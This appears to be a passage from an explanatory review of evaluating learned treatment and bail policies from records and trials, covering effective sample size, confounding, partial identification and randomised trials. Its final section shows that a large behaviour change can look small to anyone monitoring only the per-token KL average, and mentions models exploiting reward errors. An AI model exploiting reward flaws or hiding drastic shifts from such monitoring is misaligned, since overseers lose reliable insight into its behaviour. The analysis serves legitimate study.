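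The researchers also tested a neural network that only imitates clinicians. Its effective sample size was 2.46.

| Policy | Effective sample size, out of 500 | Decisions with a ratio above 20 or below 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | 2.46 | 0.2% |
| Language-model system | 1.9 | 47% |
| Always the dose with the best expected outcome | 1.09 | 92% |
| Random doses | 1.0 | 0.8% |

Hardly any of the imitator's individual decisions were far from clinical practice. But Pei and colleagues compared the imitator with a second network that estimates what clinicians do, and small differences between the two networks multiplied over a patient's stay. The researchers also sharpened the imitator's probabilities, so it favoured common choices somewhat more strongly than clinicians do.

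A simple example shows how quickly the effective sample size can fall. Suppose one network always gives the recorded dose either twice or half the probability that the other does. For the ratios to average 1, a third of them must be 2 and the rest ½. The average squared ratio is then 1.5 for one decision, and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, when the ratios for ten decisions are multiplied together. The effective sample size falls from 500 to about 9 after ten decisions and to about 1 after 15.

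A low effective sample size over a whole stay therefore shows that reweighting these records cannot reliably estimate a policy's value, but it does not show that the policy is unlike human practice. The measure barely separates a policy that imitates doctors from one that gives random doses. All four policies in the table, including the imitator, fall below Steier's proposed minimum of 200. A safety rule based on this number would reject both the imitator and the random policy, leaving the doctors as the only fallback.

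Counting extreme ratios for single decisions also fails. It separates the imitator from the policy that always takes the dose with the best expected outcome, but by this measure, random dosing looks almost as familiar as imitation, even though it would be an appalling way to treat patients. Random dosing gives every combination of doses a probability of 4%, which is rarely more than 20 times higher or lower than the combination's probability under past human behaviour.

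At a second hospital, with 571 patients, Pei and colleagues kept each policy closer to local practice by mixing its probabilities with those of the local doctors until no ratio exceeded 20 and the effective sample size in a validation group was at least ten patients. Two numerical versions of the system then had effective sample sizes of at least 173 in groups of about 190. Once the language-model system's policy was close enough to local practice to evaluate, its estimated gain over clinicians shrank to 0.06, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.17, so the evidence no longer clearly favoured it. The restriction may not be the only reason for the smaller gain, because the second hospital had different patients and the test covered only vasopressor doses.

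### Choosing among common treatments

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) base treatment policies on what the records can support. They use decision trees to sort patients into groups that doctors treat similarly, then allow only the k most common treatments in each group. With k = 1, every patient gets the most common treatment in their group. With a larger k, one version of the policy chooses among the permitted treatments in the same proportions as doctors do, and the other always chooses the permitted treatment with the best average outcome in the group.

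The researchers tested this on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis, repeating each analysis with 50 random splits of the data. The arthritis score is higher when the disease is less active. The sepsis score is 100 for a survivor and −100 for a patient who dies, as in the AI Clinician, but it covers only the first 24 hours of treatment.

| Policy | Arthritis: estimated value | Arthritis: effective sample size | Sepsis: estimated value | Sepsis: effective sample size |
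|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Top two, doctors' proportions | 0.0 | 566 | 74.6 | 278 |
| Top three, doctors' proportions | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Top two, best outcome | 1.2 | 19 | 80.7 | 16 |
| Top three, best outcome | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 3 | 86.0 | 14 |
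| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1 | 97.9 | 2 |

When the policy chooses among the allowed treatments in the same proportions as doctors did, allowing more treatments brings it closer to actual practice. In arthritis, allowing three treatments instead of one raised the effective sample size from 406 to 639 but cut the estimated improvement from 1.8 points to 0.6. In sepsis, the effective sample size rose tenfold and the estimated improvement stayed small, between 2.5 and 3.5 points. A gain of 3.5 points corresponds to mortality falling by less than two percentage points.

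When the policy picks the treatment with the best outcome, allowing more treatments reduces overlap. The estimated gains become much larger, but they depend on an effective sample size of 7 to 19 patients. This is partly because a treatment can be among the three most common and still be rare. If doctors use three options 97%, 2% and 1% of the time, the policy may give everyone the option used 1% of the time. A rule based on rank therefore also needs a minimum propensity or number of records.

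Taken literally, the last row means that giving random doses would reduce mortality from 14% to 1%. About 86% of these patients survived, so when one or two of them have almost all the weight, the estimate is usually close to 100 and occasionally close to −100. The typical estimate is therefore far too high for any policy that few patients' treatment matched. The same effect would explain the AI Clinician's 84.5.

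Of these changes, giving arthritis patients the most common treatment has the best support. Its estimated improvement of 1.8 points is based on an effective sample size of about 400 patients, and the estimates varied little between splits. If doctors sometimes depart from common practice by mistake, following the majority would prevent some of those mistakes. But they may also depart from it for good reasons that the records omit, and patients who receive the usual treatment may do better because their cases are simpler. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden differences would make the policies that choose treatments by outcome look better than they are.

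Allowing several treatments and letting the doctor choose among them would preserve some of the doctor's unrecorded knowledge. The evaluation doesn't measure this benefit, because it assumes doctors choose among the treatments in fixed proportions within each group. The method also can't correct a mistake that almost all doctors make, and the policy would repeat that mistake for every patient.

### One yes-or-no decision

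Dividing the records among 25 dose combinations soon leaves few for each one. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a study known as OVISS, reduced the choice to whether to start a second drug, vasopressin, in patients with septic shock who already receive norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. The system recommends starting vasopressin or waiting, and it does so every hour for up to 120 hours.

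The researchers developed the rule using the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, then tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other American hospitals. In those 227 hospitals, doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, while the rule recommended it for 87%. The rule also recommended starting vasopressin slightly earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

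The adjusted odds of death in hospital were lower in hours when doctors acted as the rule recommended (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If this were a causal effect on a patient's overall risk, it would reduce a 40% chance of dying to about 35%.

A single yes-or-no choice gives better coverage in any one hour, but the policy still differs greatly from what doctors do. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 of the patients who received it, but doctors started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them. Most agreement between doctors and the rule must therefore come from hours when the rule did not recommend starting the drug and doctors did not start it. Simha and colleagues found the same pattern with discharges from intensive care. An average over all hours is weak evidence of how much starting vasopressin would benefit the thousands of patients who would newly receive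 it.

Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for confounding in several ways. One was to calculate an E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. The E-value was 1.46, so a factor associated with a 46% difference in each would be enough. By the same formula, a difference of about 27% in each would be enough to make the interval include no effect. The records omitted the source of the infection and how quickly doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly matter that much.

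Adding characteristics of the hospital and intensive care unit to the analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01) in the largest outside group. This points in the same direction as the main result but is compatible with no effect.

Two further tests checked for associations that should not exist. Following the rule had no clear association with whether patients died in an odd or even hour. But sicker patients would be more likely to die in both kinds of hour, so this test could find no association even if severity of illness confounded the main result. Starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock also had no clear association with mortality. This result is more informative because it suggests that the analysis would not make every rule for starting the drug appear to save lives.

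The result was sensitive to choices that have little to do with medicine. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour time steps or weighted each part of the reward equally. When they discounted later rewards more heavily, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1. Overall, the evidence makes earlier vasopressin a good candidate for a trial, which Kalimouttou and colleagues recommend before any use at the bedside.

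### A reward that reflects how ill patients were

Rhee studied a registry of stroke patients from 20 large hospitals in South Korea. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The system chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots or lower cholesterol, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. It had 421 pieces of information about each patient.

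Even with so many patients and only two decisions, coverage was very poor. Doctors gave 59% of patients two antiplatelet drugs, which stop blood cells from clumping together, but only 1.7% a single antiplatelet drug without a statin. Under the standard reward, the learned policy had an effective sample size of 94 patients, or 0.21% of the sample. The largest importance weight was close to a thousand trillion.

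Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the long-term result of following a given policy from each state. This method avoids enormous weights but has to extrapolate where there are few records. Its estimates were still more conservative than the learning algorithm's own predictions, which were 5 to 131 times higher across about 450 training runs.

The standard reward was based on disability after three months, scored from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death, with an extra penalty for death and a small bonus for near-complete recovery. A second version added a penalty if the patient's condition worsened sharply within 72 hours. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment, and used the difference between actual and predicted disability as the reward. The most thorough version also subtracted the predicted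 risk of early worsening.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Disability minus its prediction | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 0.291 |
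| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year minus its prediction | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 | 0.843 |

The apparent gain of 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002, fell to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Even the larger figure was tiny in practice, since one point on the disability scale is worth 0.167. Correcting only the disability part and leaving the penalty for early worsening unchanged gave an estimate of −0.0065, with an interval entirely below zero. The system therefore looked clearly better than doctors, clearly worse, or about the same, depending on how the researcher defined the reward.

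Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". Suppose 500 patients have mild strokes and end up with an average disability of 1, and 500 have severe strokes and end up with 3, whatever drugs they take. Doctors give regimen A to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, and regimen B to everyone else. Average disability is 1.4 with A and 2.6 with B. A system that does not fully account for severity will recommend A to everyone and expect a large improvement. If it instead learns from the difference between actual disability and the disability predicted from severity, that difference averages zero for both regimens, and A's apparent advantage disappears.

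As with the hospital's sturdy and frail patients, better coverage would not prevent this mistake. Each regimen has a propensity of at least 0.2 in both groups, above the usual cut-off of 0.1.

The registry provides some evidence of this. In a separate analysis, Rhee predicted outcomes with and without a treatment and compared the two. Subtracting baseline prognosis removed 75% of the apparent effect among all patients, and 90% among the 9,900 whose propensities lay between 0.1 and 0.9. This second group would pass a coverage test, but most of the apparent effect in it was still an artefact.

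"Reward-embedded confounding" is the familiar problem of imperfect adjustment for severity. Subtracting a prediction based only on information from before treatment cannot change the true difference between two policies, because both start with the same patients. It changes the estimate only if the original analysis did not adjust properly. That could happen because the model of outcomes fitted poorly, or because the prediction used information that the system lacked. The prediction model had 743 pieces of baseline information, and the system had 421.

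Other differences could account for part of the fall. The system learned a new policy under each reward, and the corrected rewards dropped the extra terms for death and near-complete recovery. The comparison is good evidence that the original gain was unreliable, but it does not measure how much of that gain came from confounding.

Rhee also reports that the gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of about 18, far above the 1.46 in OVISS, and concludes that E-values fail to detect this kind of confounding. But the calculation, which Rhee calls non-standard, divides the gain by its standard error. The result therefore grows with the precision of the estimate, so a very small gain can have a huge E-value if there are enough records. It does not show how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the gain.

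The p-values in the table are also less exact than they look. Each comes from 15 evaluations of the same patients, using a five-way split repeated three times, but the test treats the evaluations as independent. A result near zero does not rule out a small benefit. Rhee says the correction may remove up to 27% of a real treatment effect, and puts the gain at about 0.0045 after allowing for this.

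The dataset was also a poor test of learning from sequences, because about 98% of the recorded information was the same at both decisions. The main exception was stroke severity after 24 hours, which was missing for about 80% of patients. About 4,900 patients were left out because they had no recorded outcome, and their strokes were more severe on average. The detailed comparison of rewards used only one learning algorithm, although an earlier test of five types found no convincing improvement with any of them.

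The hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, received anticoagulants, the drugs that guidelines recommend for them. That left little for a system to improve and few records of what happens without the drugs. Rhee's direct comparison included only 527 patients who had not taken anticoagulants. Patients who took the drugs appeared to have more repeat strokes and other recurrences, probably because they had been more seriously ill from the start.

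## What randomised studies show

A randomised trial avoids the confounding that makes hospital records hard to interpret, but only for the options it assigns by chance. A learning system may need to change decisions that the trial did not randomise.

### A bail experiment with no overlap

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home on a signed promise to return to court, called a signature bond, or has to pay cash bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge gets advice from an algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for age, current charges and criminal history to produce three scores. One rates the risk that the person will miss a court date and another the risk of a new crime, both from 1 to 6. The third is a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

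A person with four points or more gets the violence flag. A current violent offence counts for two points, or three if the person is 20 or younger. A pending charge and a previous conviction add one each, and previous violent convictions add one or two. The county then combines the scores into a recommendation, which is cash bail for anyone with a flag.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, asked whether data from a randomised trial of the PSA could show how to improve it. The trial covered 1,891 first arrests that came before a single judge, who saw the PSA in 948 randomly selected cases. Random assignment ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

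The scores were deterministic. Everyone with four points had a flag and nobody with three points did, so the propensity of any other score is zero. This is a structural violation of overlap, and more cases from the same system would not fix it.

The trial gives good evidence about one alternative, withholding the PSA altogether. That option has a propensity of 0.5 for everyone, so the county could compare it directly with showing the PSA for any group with enough cases. But the trial cannot directly show how the judge would treat someone whose PSA lists five points and no flag. A system that may change policy only where the records provide evidence would therefore have to leave every score as it is.

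### Bounding the outcomes nobody saw

Partial identification means finding a range for a quantity that the data cannot determine exactly. Suppose 7% of people with a flag commit a new violent offence. From the records alone, the figure for the same people without the flag could be anything from 0% to 100%. An assumption about how outcomes vary between similar people narrows that range.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use such ranges to choose a new rule in four steps:

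1. Where the new rule agrees with the existing one, use the recorded outcomes.
2. Where it disagrees, work out every outcome that is consistent with both the records and the assumption.
3. Take the worst of these outcomes and calculate how much better or worse the new rule would then be than the existing one.
4. Choose the rule for which this worst-case difference is highest.

A new rule is scored only on decisions where it differs from the existing rule, so the existing rule always scores zero. The method therefore changes the rule only if the change would be an improvement even in the worst case. If the assumption is true and the recorded rates are exact, the new rule cannot be worse on average. When data are limited, the method uses a confidence interval in place of each recorded rate, which widens the ranges and makes it more likely to keep the existing rule.

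This resembles pessimism, but most of the uncertainty here would remain even with unlimited records, because it comes from never having seen the alternative.

### How smoothness limits the change

A small example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose people with 0, 1, 2 and 3 points have no flag, and 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of them, respectively, commit a new violent offence. People with 4, 5 and 6 points have a flag, and their rates are 6%, 7% and 8%. Suppose also that there are enough records to make these figures exact.

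If the rate without the flag changes by at most λ percentage points from one score to the next, it can be no higher than 5 + λ at 4 points, 5 + 2λ at 5 points and 5 + 3λ at 6 points. If an offence is ten times as bad as a flag, removing a flag is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of an offence by less than 10 percentage points.

| Assumed limit λ | Worst-case rise at 4 points | At 5 points | At 6 points | New cut-off for the flag |
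|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | No flags at all |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 5 |
| 12 | 11 | 22 | 33 | 4 (unchanged) |

Every row uses the same records and differs only in its assumption. The results also depend on the weight given to an offence. If one offence counts as much as 20 flags, a rise of 5 points is enough to cancel the benefit, and the cut-offs in the first three rows become 6, 5 and 4.

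The records give only a lower limit for λ. Here the rate changes by one point between neighbouring scores, so λ must be at least 1. It may need to be larger, because the rate without a flag could jump at exactly the score where the flags begin.

In the real study, Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the smoothness assumption to the effect of showing the PSA, which they could calculate because the judge decided about half of the cases without it. Effects usually vary less between people than outcomes do, so a tighter limit is easier to defend. The largest change in the estimated effect between neighbouring scores was 1.6 percentage points among people without a flag and 43 points among people with one. They multiplied both figures by a safety factor, usually 3.

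With a limit of 4.8 points per score, the data provide a good deal of information about what would happen if some people lost their flag, but with a limit of 130 points per score, they provide none about what would happen if more people got one. The data could therefore support a more lenient flag but hardly a stricter one.

The 43-point jump is between people with five points and people with six, and it may be mostly noise. At most about 17 people, spread over both halves of the trial, had six points, because the PSA automatically recommended cash bail in 347 cases, a flag was only one of several possible reasons for that, and about 5% of people with a flag had six points. Still, the limit of 4.8 comes from people with three points or fewer, and the method applies it to people with four or more. If the effect of leaving out the flag can also jump in that range, the limit is too tight.

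### What could change in Dane County

The researchers expressed the harm of a violent offence as an equivalent number of flags, because any choice about flags has to weigh them against violent offences. They tried a range of values and left the right figure to policy-makers and the communities affected. The table gives their main results, with a confidence level of 80% for the first two rows.

| Part of the PSA | Assumption about effects | Change that the data supported |
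|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for the violence flag | Smooth from one score to the next | Raise it from 4 to at least 6 if an offence costs up to 7 flags |
| Points behind the violence flag | Each risk factor has its own separate effect | Fewer points for violent offences and convictions at middling costs, none from 14 flags upwards |
| Points behind the violence flag | Pairs of risk factors can also interact | None if an offence costs more than one flag |
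| Scores for missed court dates and new crimes | Either of the two above | None |
| Signature bond or cash bail | Each score has its own separate effect | None, unless both the cost and the confidence level are low |

The cut-off was the same for every safety factor from 1 to 10 when an offence was weighted as equal to seven flags or fewer, but depended on the factor at higher weights. With a factor of 3, the cut-off went back to 4 once an offence was weighted as equal to 13 flags or more.

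Raising the cut-off to 6 would remove 95% of the flags. The data support this change because showing the PSA had no noticeable effect on violent offences except among people with six points. Among people with five points, showing the PSA raised the share who got cash bail by more than 30 percentage points without a matching fall in violent offences.

Whether seven or 13 flags is a lot to equate with one offence depends on one's values. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey by Stevenson and Mayson in which half of the respondents rated being assaulted as equivalent to between five days and six months in detention. By those ratings, an assault is between one-sixth and six times as bad as a month in detention. A flag is much less serious than that month, because it only makes detention more likely. If it raises the chance of a month in detention by 30 percentage points, an assault is as bad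 as about 0.6 to 20 flags. The data would support a more lenient flag over much of that range, but not at the top.

The results for the points depend heavily on whether risk factors are assumed to interact. If each risk factor has a separate effect, the data can determine all of these effects, because some people with any given risk factor have a flag and others don't. If pairs of factors can interact, the data can't determine every effect. For example, someone with a current violent offence and three earlier violent convictions has at least four points and so always has a flag, which means there are no data on that combination without one. The researchers also found weak evidence of interactions among people with a flag (p = 0.067), and they warn against reading too much into the result for separate effects.

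The two six-level scores are harder still, because learning the separate effects would require data on people at all six levels for each value of each risk factor, and the scoring rules make that impossible.

If the two scores have separate effects, researchers can work out the effect of recommending cash bail within a narrow band of scores. But cash bail was recommended for only three people with a new-crime score of 3. With no allowance for chance, the method would have recommended cash bail for more people in this band as it gave more weight to avoiding an offence. This change disappeared when the researchers made even the slightest allowance for chance.

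### How far the guarantee goes

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that, if the assumption about effects is true, the new rule is unlikely to be much worse than the old one. As with several earlier guarantees, the margin is too wide to be useful here. With 1,891 cases and an offence counted as ten times as bad as a flag, their general formula allows a loss equal to 4.8 flags per person, before adding a term for how flexible the candidate rules are. Removing every flag would avoid at most 0.18 flags per person. The permitted chance of failure is also high, since at a confidence level of 80% it is 20% plus whatever the user allows for sampling error.

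They also point out that the rule is safe only from the point of view of whoever sets the costs. A person who is jailed may weigh those costs differently.

The *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* tests the worst-case method in a simulation with ten scores and between 500 and 2,000 records. On average, the method beat the existing rule at every setting. It never performed as well as the best possible rule, because more records did not reveal the unseen outcomes. A method that fitted a curve to the recorded outcomes and extended it did much worse than the existing rule.

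That alternative was a weak comparison because its curve had five adjustable numbers for five recorded scores. The curve could therefore fit every random fluctuation in the data, and such curves often predict very badly beyond the last point. The true outcomes in the simulation were also smoother than the worst-case method assumed. The simulation shows that careless extrapolation is dangerous, but it does not test what happens if outcomes jump where the records end.

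The appendix also reports an analysis that applies the penalty to the judge's decisions instead of the flags. This is arguably a better measure, since a flag that the judge ignores does no harm. The method then has to bound both how the judge would respond to a changed flag and what the person would do afterwards. No change to the points was safe at any confidence level above zero. The PSA had only small effects on the judge and on the people arrested, so the data provided little information about either.

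Using a single judge may have contributed to this. The judge saw the PSA in half of the cases but had the underlying risk factors in all of them, so could in principle have worked out the scores in the other half. If the judge learned roughly how the points work, the two halves of the trial would look more alike than they would with a judge who had never seen the system.

### Using the variation between judges' decisions

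A later trial in Utah offers a way around the lack of overlap. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges' access to the PSA was again randomised. This time the researchers also learn from the judges' own decisions, which vary much more than the algorithm's output.

Judges were far stricter than the PSA. Of the people it would have recommended for release without bail, judges released only about 20% when they did not see the PSA and about 28% when they did. Many people with similar records therefore got different decisions, which gives the overlap that the scores lack.

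Judges did not make their bail decisions at random, so confounding is possible again. Among people whom the PSA would have recommended releasing, and whose judge did not see it, 9.8% of those released without bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.0% of those who got cash bail. This is probably because judges tended to demand bail from people who were more likely to offend, rather than because cash bail increases crime by almost half.

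Imai and colleagues have an unusually good answer to this problem. Utah judges make the first decision from files alone, and the researchers obtained those files. They include the police officer's written account of the arrest, which a language model converts into numbers that the analysis can adjust for.

But adjusting for everything in a detailed file may leave little or no overlap, as D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest. Any remaining variation must come from differences between judges or from inconsistency, and the method needs enough of that variation to work.

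The study also considers how a good average can hide harm to individuals. Cash bail prevents crime by people who would offend only if released without it, but leads to crime by people who would offend only if they got it, perhaps because they lost a job while detained. As with the drug in group A, nobody can tell from the data which people are which.

Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the user to value each decision as a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each option. They can then estimate a policy's average value without knowing who belongs to which group. The user can still count it against a policy when someone gets cash bail who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. But the sum cannot include an extra penalty that applies only when a decision causes an offence that would not otherwise have happened, so a user who thinks that doing harm is worse than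 failing to prevent it cannot fully express that view.

### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The bail study was limited because nobody had varied the rule. For septic shock, researchers have randomised patients between broad treatment strategies, including one that resembles the AI Clinician's general advice to give less fluid and more vasopressor.

*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2026) reports the ARISE FLUIDS trial, which enrolled 1,000 patients at 51 sites in three countries. All had come to an emergency department with septic shock, and nearly all still had low blood pressure after at least a litre of fluid. In one group, doctors stopped giving large amounts of fluid and started a vasopressor at once. In the other, they gave as much as another litre of fluid within an hour, then more if needed, and added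 a vasopressor if the fluid was not enough. Doctors followed the assigned strategy for six to 24 hours, and the final analysis included 963 patients.

| | Early vasopressors, less fluid | More fluid, later vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in the first 24 hours | 1,140 ml | 2,248 ml |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median time until the vasopressor started | 0.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
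| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died within 90 days | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid on the lungs | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The difference in days alive and out of hospital was 0.0, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 2.7. The trial was designed to detect a difference of seven days. The effect on mortality is less certain. The death rate was 14.4% with more fluid, and the interval for the relative risk is compatible with a rate from about 12% to 22% with early vasopressors. Fewer patients developed fluid on the lungs with early vasopressors, but doctors knew which treatment each patient had received, which may have affected what they reported.

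An earlier American trial, CLOVERS, compared similar strategies in more than 1,500 patients at 60 centres. It found no significant difference in deaths before discharge home by day 90, according to *New Data Show Two Common Strategies for Early Treatment of Low Blood Pressure in Sepsis Are Equally Effective* (2023), a statement from BIDMC, one of the hospitals that led the trial.

These results make it very unlikely that a general shift towards less fluid and earlier vasopressors would save most of the patients who now die, although the AI Clinician's original evaluation seemed to imply that it would. They are stronger evidence against such a large estimate than against the system itself, because the AI Clinician does not give every patient the same advice.

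Suppose early vasopressors lower mortality from 15% to 11% in half of all patients and raise it from 15% to 19% in the other half. A trial that randomised all patients to early vasopressors or more fluid would find 15% mortality in both arms. A system that could distinguish the two kinds of patient would give early vasopressors only to those they help, lowering overall mortality to 13%.

Peake and colleagues looked for such differences by age, sex, severity of illness, blood lactate, earlier fluid and source of infection, and found no meaningful ones. But the subgroup estimates were uncertain by several days in either direction. The subgroups are also much coarser than the 750 patient states the AI Clinician distinguishes.

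The treatments also differ. The trial tested two strategies at the start of care and let doctors choose the vasopressor dose, while the AI Clinician repeatedly adjusts the doses of both fluid and vasopressor and was trained on records of patients already in intensive care. The trial also excluded people who had already received more than two litres of fluid and those whom doctors considered unsuitable, such as some with heart failure.

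The trial's data could still test a simpler kind of individual advice, a rule that picks one of the two strategies for each patient on arrival. The trial randomly assigned each patient to either strategy with probability 0.5, so about 480 of the 963 patients will have received the strategy the rule picks, without confounding. That would be enough to estimate mortality under the rule to within about three percentage points. By contrast, the sepsis policies that researchers evaluated from hospital records often had effective sample sizes below ten.

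An error of three points is still too large to confirm the two-point gain in the example above, but it would be small enough to disprove a false prediction that a system would prevent nearly every death.

### When to start vasopressin

A large American trial called VASSPR is testing a simpler version of the OVISS rule's advice to start vasopressin earlier. It compares advising doctors to start vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram of body weight per minute with advising them to wait for a higher dose. Whole groups of patients switch between the two recommendations over time.

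BiotechHunter's copy of the registration for the *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants, a start in February 2024 and an expected end of data collection for the main outcome on 31 July 2026. Syfrah, another site that republishes registrations, gives that outcome as death from any cause within 28 days. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

VASSPR's results may not settle whether OVISS was right. The main OVISS estimate, if causal, corresponds to a fall in mortality of about five percentage points. With about 1,000 patients in each arm, VASSPR's margin of error on the difference in mortality would be roughly four percentage points, and assigning patients in groups rather than individually makes it wider. VASSPR would therefore have a fair chance of missing a real five-point benefit.

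The difference in treatment between VASSPR's two groups is probably smaller too. Many patients whose doctors wait for a higher dose of other vasopressors will get vasopressin a few hours later anyway, whereas the OVISS rule would have nearly tripled its use. VASSPR also bases the decision on that dose alone, while the OVISS rule uses the patient's condition each hour. A clear benefit would support starting vasopressin earlier in general, but would not show that the learned rule leads to better timing than a fixed threshold.

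### Testing the advice itself

No randomised trial appears to have reported what happens to patients when doctors follow the AI Clinician. The closest prospective evidence is an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, which used written cases and so could not measure patient outcomes.

The obvious trial would follow the Dane County design and randomly choose which doctors or patients get the advice. It would measure the effect of the whole arrangement, including how often doctors follow the system and whether they overrule it in the right cases. That is the most useful result for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

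Such a trial would need to be very large. Suppose 16% of patients die, and the advice would lower this to 14% if doctors always followed it. A trial would then need about 10,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the advice changes treatment for only 30% of the patients who would benefit, mortality falls by 0.6 percentage points instead of two, and the trial needs about 115,000 patients. The small effects in Dane County suggest that this dilution is a real problem.

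Hospitals could instead randomise the treatment itself when doctors consider both options acceptable. Syfrah also lists a pilot study of this kind, called CASPER, in which software in a hospital's electronic records system would assign patients with septic shock to early or standard vasopressin. The main question is whether this produces two groups that start vasopressin at different times. If it does, routine care would generate records with known propensities and good overlap, at least for this decision. A learning system could then change when vasopressin starts, using evidence that ordinary records cannot provide.

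## What happens when language models are held close to human text

Developers can calculate exactly how likely a language model is to give a particular reply. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. A hospital can only estimate how likely its doctors were to choose each treatment, so it should be easier to limit how far a system departs from a language model's ordinary behaviour than from that of doctors.

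### Human text as a behaviour policy

Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, then usually train it further on good answers to sample questions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model imitates people and can serve as the behaviour policy, with the prompt as the state and the reply as the action. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also treats fine-tuning as imitation learning in which a whole reply is one action.

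But the imitator's exact probabilities may differ from those of the people it imitates. Joshi and colleagues prove that the usual training method, which makes the recorded answers as probable as possible, can fail on new questions even if every recorded answer is correct. A maths question may have millions of correct solutions that differ only in approach or wording, and learning how often people write each one is harder than learning to write one of them. Their method learns what makes an answer correct, so the number of examples it needs does not grow with the number of correct answers.

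### What a KL penalty limits

To do better than imitation, developers use reinforcement learning. In the version based on human feedback, a second model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and its score becomes the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual quantity to maximise as

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is often one fine-tuned to imitate human text. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the ratio of each reply's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. It is the average natural logarithm of that ratio over the new model's own replies, measured in nats. β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which is meant to stop the new model from exploiting errors in the reward.

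If training worked perfectly, each reply's probability under the new model would be its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, if one reply scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000. A one-in-a-million reply would appear about half the time if it scored 1.4 points more than every other reply.

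The penalty rules out a reply only if its reference probability is exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models usually give every token some probability, so whole replies can be extremely unlikely without being impossible. The penalty therefore discourages rare replies but hardly ever rules one out.

Because KL is an average of logarithms, even a very unusual action can be cheap. Suppose the reference model would do something once in a million times and the new model does it half the time. If nothing else changes, the KL is

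½ × ln(0.5 / 0.000001) + ½ × ln(0.5 / 0.999999) ≈ 6.2 nats.

Over a 500-token reply, that averages about 0.012 nats per token, which would look like a small change to anyone monitoring only the per-token average.

### How far developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in the 2025 version of their paper that all cutting-edge language models have a KL penalty tying them to a purely predictive model. Published training methods no longer support so broad a claim. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, recommends varying the penalty's strength by subject and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and maths problems, dropped the penalty because the reference model needed to compute it did not fit in memory. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the penalty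 in its formula but sets its strength to zero.

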